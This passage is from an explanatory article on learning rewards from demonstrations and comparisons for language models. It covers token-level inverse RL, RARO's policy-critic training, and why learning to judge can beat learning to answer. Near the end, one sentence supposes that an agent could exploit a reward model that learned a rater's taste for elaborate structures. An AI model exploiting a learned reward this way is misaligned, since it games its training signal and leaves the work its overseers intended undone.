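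The extra term links each prediction to what comes next. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 50%, whose logarithm is −0.69, and γ is 1. The penalty is zero if the value of the text falls by 0.69 after that token, and 0.48λ if the value stays the same. To keep the penalty low, the model must assign a lower value to the text after an unlikely token, while plain cloning treats each token separately.

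In tests on mathematics, summaries and translation, this method matched or slightly outperformed cloning, and its answers were usually more varied. It can work from the existing demonstrations alone. For the smallest model, one training step took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for cloning. Having the model write new answers during training more than doubled the time and improved performance very little. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this small gain to the fact that a language model can only add text. It can't undo an earlier token the way a driver can steer back on course, so practice can't teach it to recover exactly.

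New answers did make the inferred reward agree better with standard measures of quality. The rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries on one common measure, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. (Zero means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking.) The figures for cloning were all close to zero. The correlation for mathematics was probably low because only the final number in a written solution affected its score.

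### Learning to reason from answers alone

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved how language models reason about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Other fields have plenty of expert answers but no such checker. These answers rarely include the expert's reasoning, so a model that only imitates the answers doesn't learn how to reach them.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) addresses this with RARO, a method derived from GAIL. One language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic compares that answer with the expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice, and the policy receives 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. If the critic declares a tie, each receives a smaller reward.

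Allowing ties solves a problem with GAIL. Once the policy is as good as the expert, a critic that has to choose between them can do no better than chance, so the policy's reward becomes random. If the critic receives a reward of 0.55 for a tie, one of the values Cai and colleagues tried, its best strategy is to declare a tie whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The policy then receives a steady reward.

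Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks: Countdown, which requires combining four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems; and writing poems. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each poem was better than an expert's. The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the models for the other two tasks had 7 billion.

| Training | Countdown: correct | DeepMath: correct | Poems: preferred to the expert's |
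|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Cloning the answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

On Countdown, the RARO model learned to try combinations and backtrack when they failed, although none of the demonstrations showed this. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 61% as it was allowed to reason for longer, while the cloned model stayed at 41%. Unlike cloning, IRL is meant to let a model find its own way to produce answers like the expert's, as the RARO model did here.

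A simpler approach rewards the model when its reasoning makes the expert's answer more probable. It scored only 2.2% on Countdown, probably because the untrained model's probabilities contained too little information. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model that starts with almost no chance of reaching the expert's answer learns nothing from one reward of this kind.

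When demonstrations include reasoning, a critic can judge the individual steps, but it may learn to recognise the expert's style instead of good reasoning. To prevent this, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, counted the model's own reasoning as good whenever it reached the expert's answer. They also added errors to some of the expert's reasoning and counted that as bad, so the good and bad examples each included both the expert's style and the model's.

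Fanconi and colleagues' method outperformed cloning in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but they counted the best of three versions for each combination, which favours their method. On school mathematics, it raised one model's accuracy from 70.1% to 85.8%. Scoring every token instead of only the last reduced that 85.8% to 38.4%. They used no outside checker, but comparing final answers with an expert's is a form of checking that works for mathematics and not for poems.

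Other researchers have continued this work. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses a judge that trains alongside the model, and the model's only reward is the judge's estimate of how likely an answer is to have come from the reference collection. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a checker with a discriminator trained on human answers, because a correct answer can still be poor in ways that the checker doesn't measure. The same combination might suit someone who wants an arch that stands and looks as if a person designed it.

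### Why learning to judge can work better than learning to answer

It is surprising that learning a reward first helps at all. The reward comes from the same data that could train the model directly, so it can't contain any additional information about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training directly and training on a learned reward produce the same policy under ideal conditions. The rewards that the program can learn must correspond exactly to the policies it can learn, and both kinds of training must find the best solution.

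In practice, learning a reward first still worked better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimisation method for both approaches. One approach fitted the model directly to the comparisons. The other first learned a reward, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and trained the model on the best and the worst. GPT-4o preferred the second approach's summaries by 10 to 12 percentage points over a range of dataset sizes. Extra training on the original comparisons didn't account for the difference, and adding many more posts for the model to summarise during training barely increased it.

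They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and a simpler rule takes fewer examples to learn. Once the program has learned a simple reward, reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that do well on it, instead of every policy that might fit the data.

For example, a maze of 100 squares with four directions to choose from in each has 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 139. If the learner has a map and only needs to find out which square is the exit, there are 100 possible rewards, and the logarithm is about 4.6. By the counting argument that Foster and colleagues used, learning the policy directly could take about 30 times as many examples as learning the reward. This count doesn't apply directly to reward models and policies that are neural networks, because the two are usually similar in size. Swamy and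 colleagues suggest that such networks still tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions.

If their explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing it. They first tested this with two-word summaries, which are so short that choosing the words is hardly harder than judging them, and the advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point. They then scored each summary by how many of its words appeared, in order, in a summary that a person had written. The advantage disappeared in this test, where anyone able to give the score would need to know the person's summary and could therefore copy it.

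These experiments support the explanation but don't prove it. They used fairly small models and only one kind of task, and GPT-4o did most of the judging. They also used comparisons rather than demonstrations, although Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to both. The explanation fits the RARO results less well, because RARO beat cloning by 15 percentage points on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. RARO may have done well because the critic saw the expert's answer next to the model's, which made judging easier. The cloned model also trained on answers without reasoning, so its low score may have more than one cause.

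### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate

If nobody can demonstrate a task, training has to start another way. For the arch, it could start with practice on narrower gaps or with examples from a search program. A general-purpose model may also have learned enough from related tasks to succeed occasionally. Both Q-Planning and training with a reward for finished arches require some initial success.

The second stage needs judging to be easier than doing the task, in two senses. First, the reward must be simpler for the program to learn than the policy is, which is the condition Swamy and colleagues tested. Second, the people or programs that supply the judgements must get them right, which a simple reward doesn't guarantee. For example, a reward model might easily learn that a rater likes elaborate structures, and an agent could then exploit that preference.

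Complete attempts at an arch meet both conditions, since it is much easier to see that an arch stands than to work out how to build one. Half-built arches may meet neither. A rater may have to work out how to finish an arch to know whether it can still be finished, and that is most of the work of building it. A network that predicts the answer faces the same difficulty. Comparisons should therefore help most when the agent already completes some of its arches, and least at the start of training, when a demonstration would be most useful.
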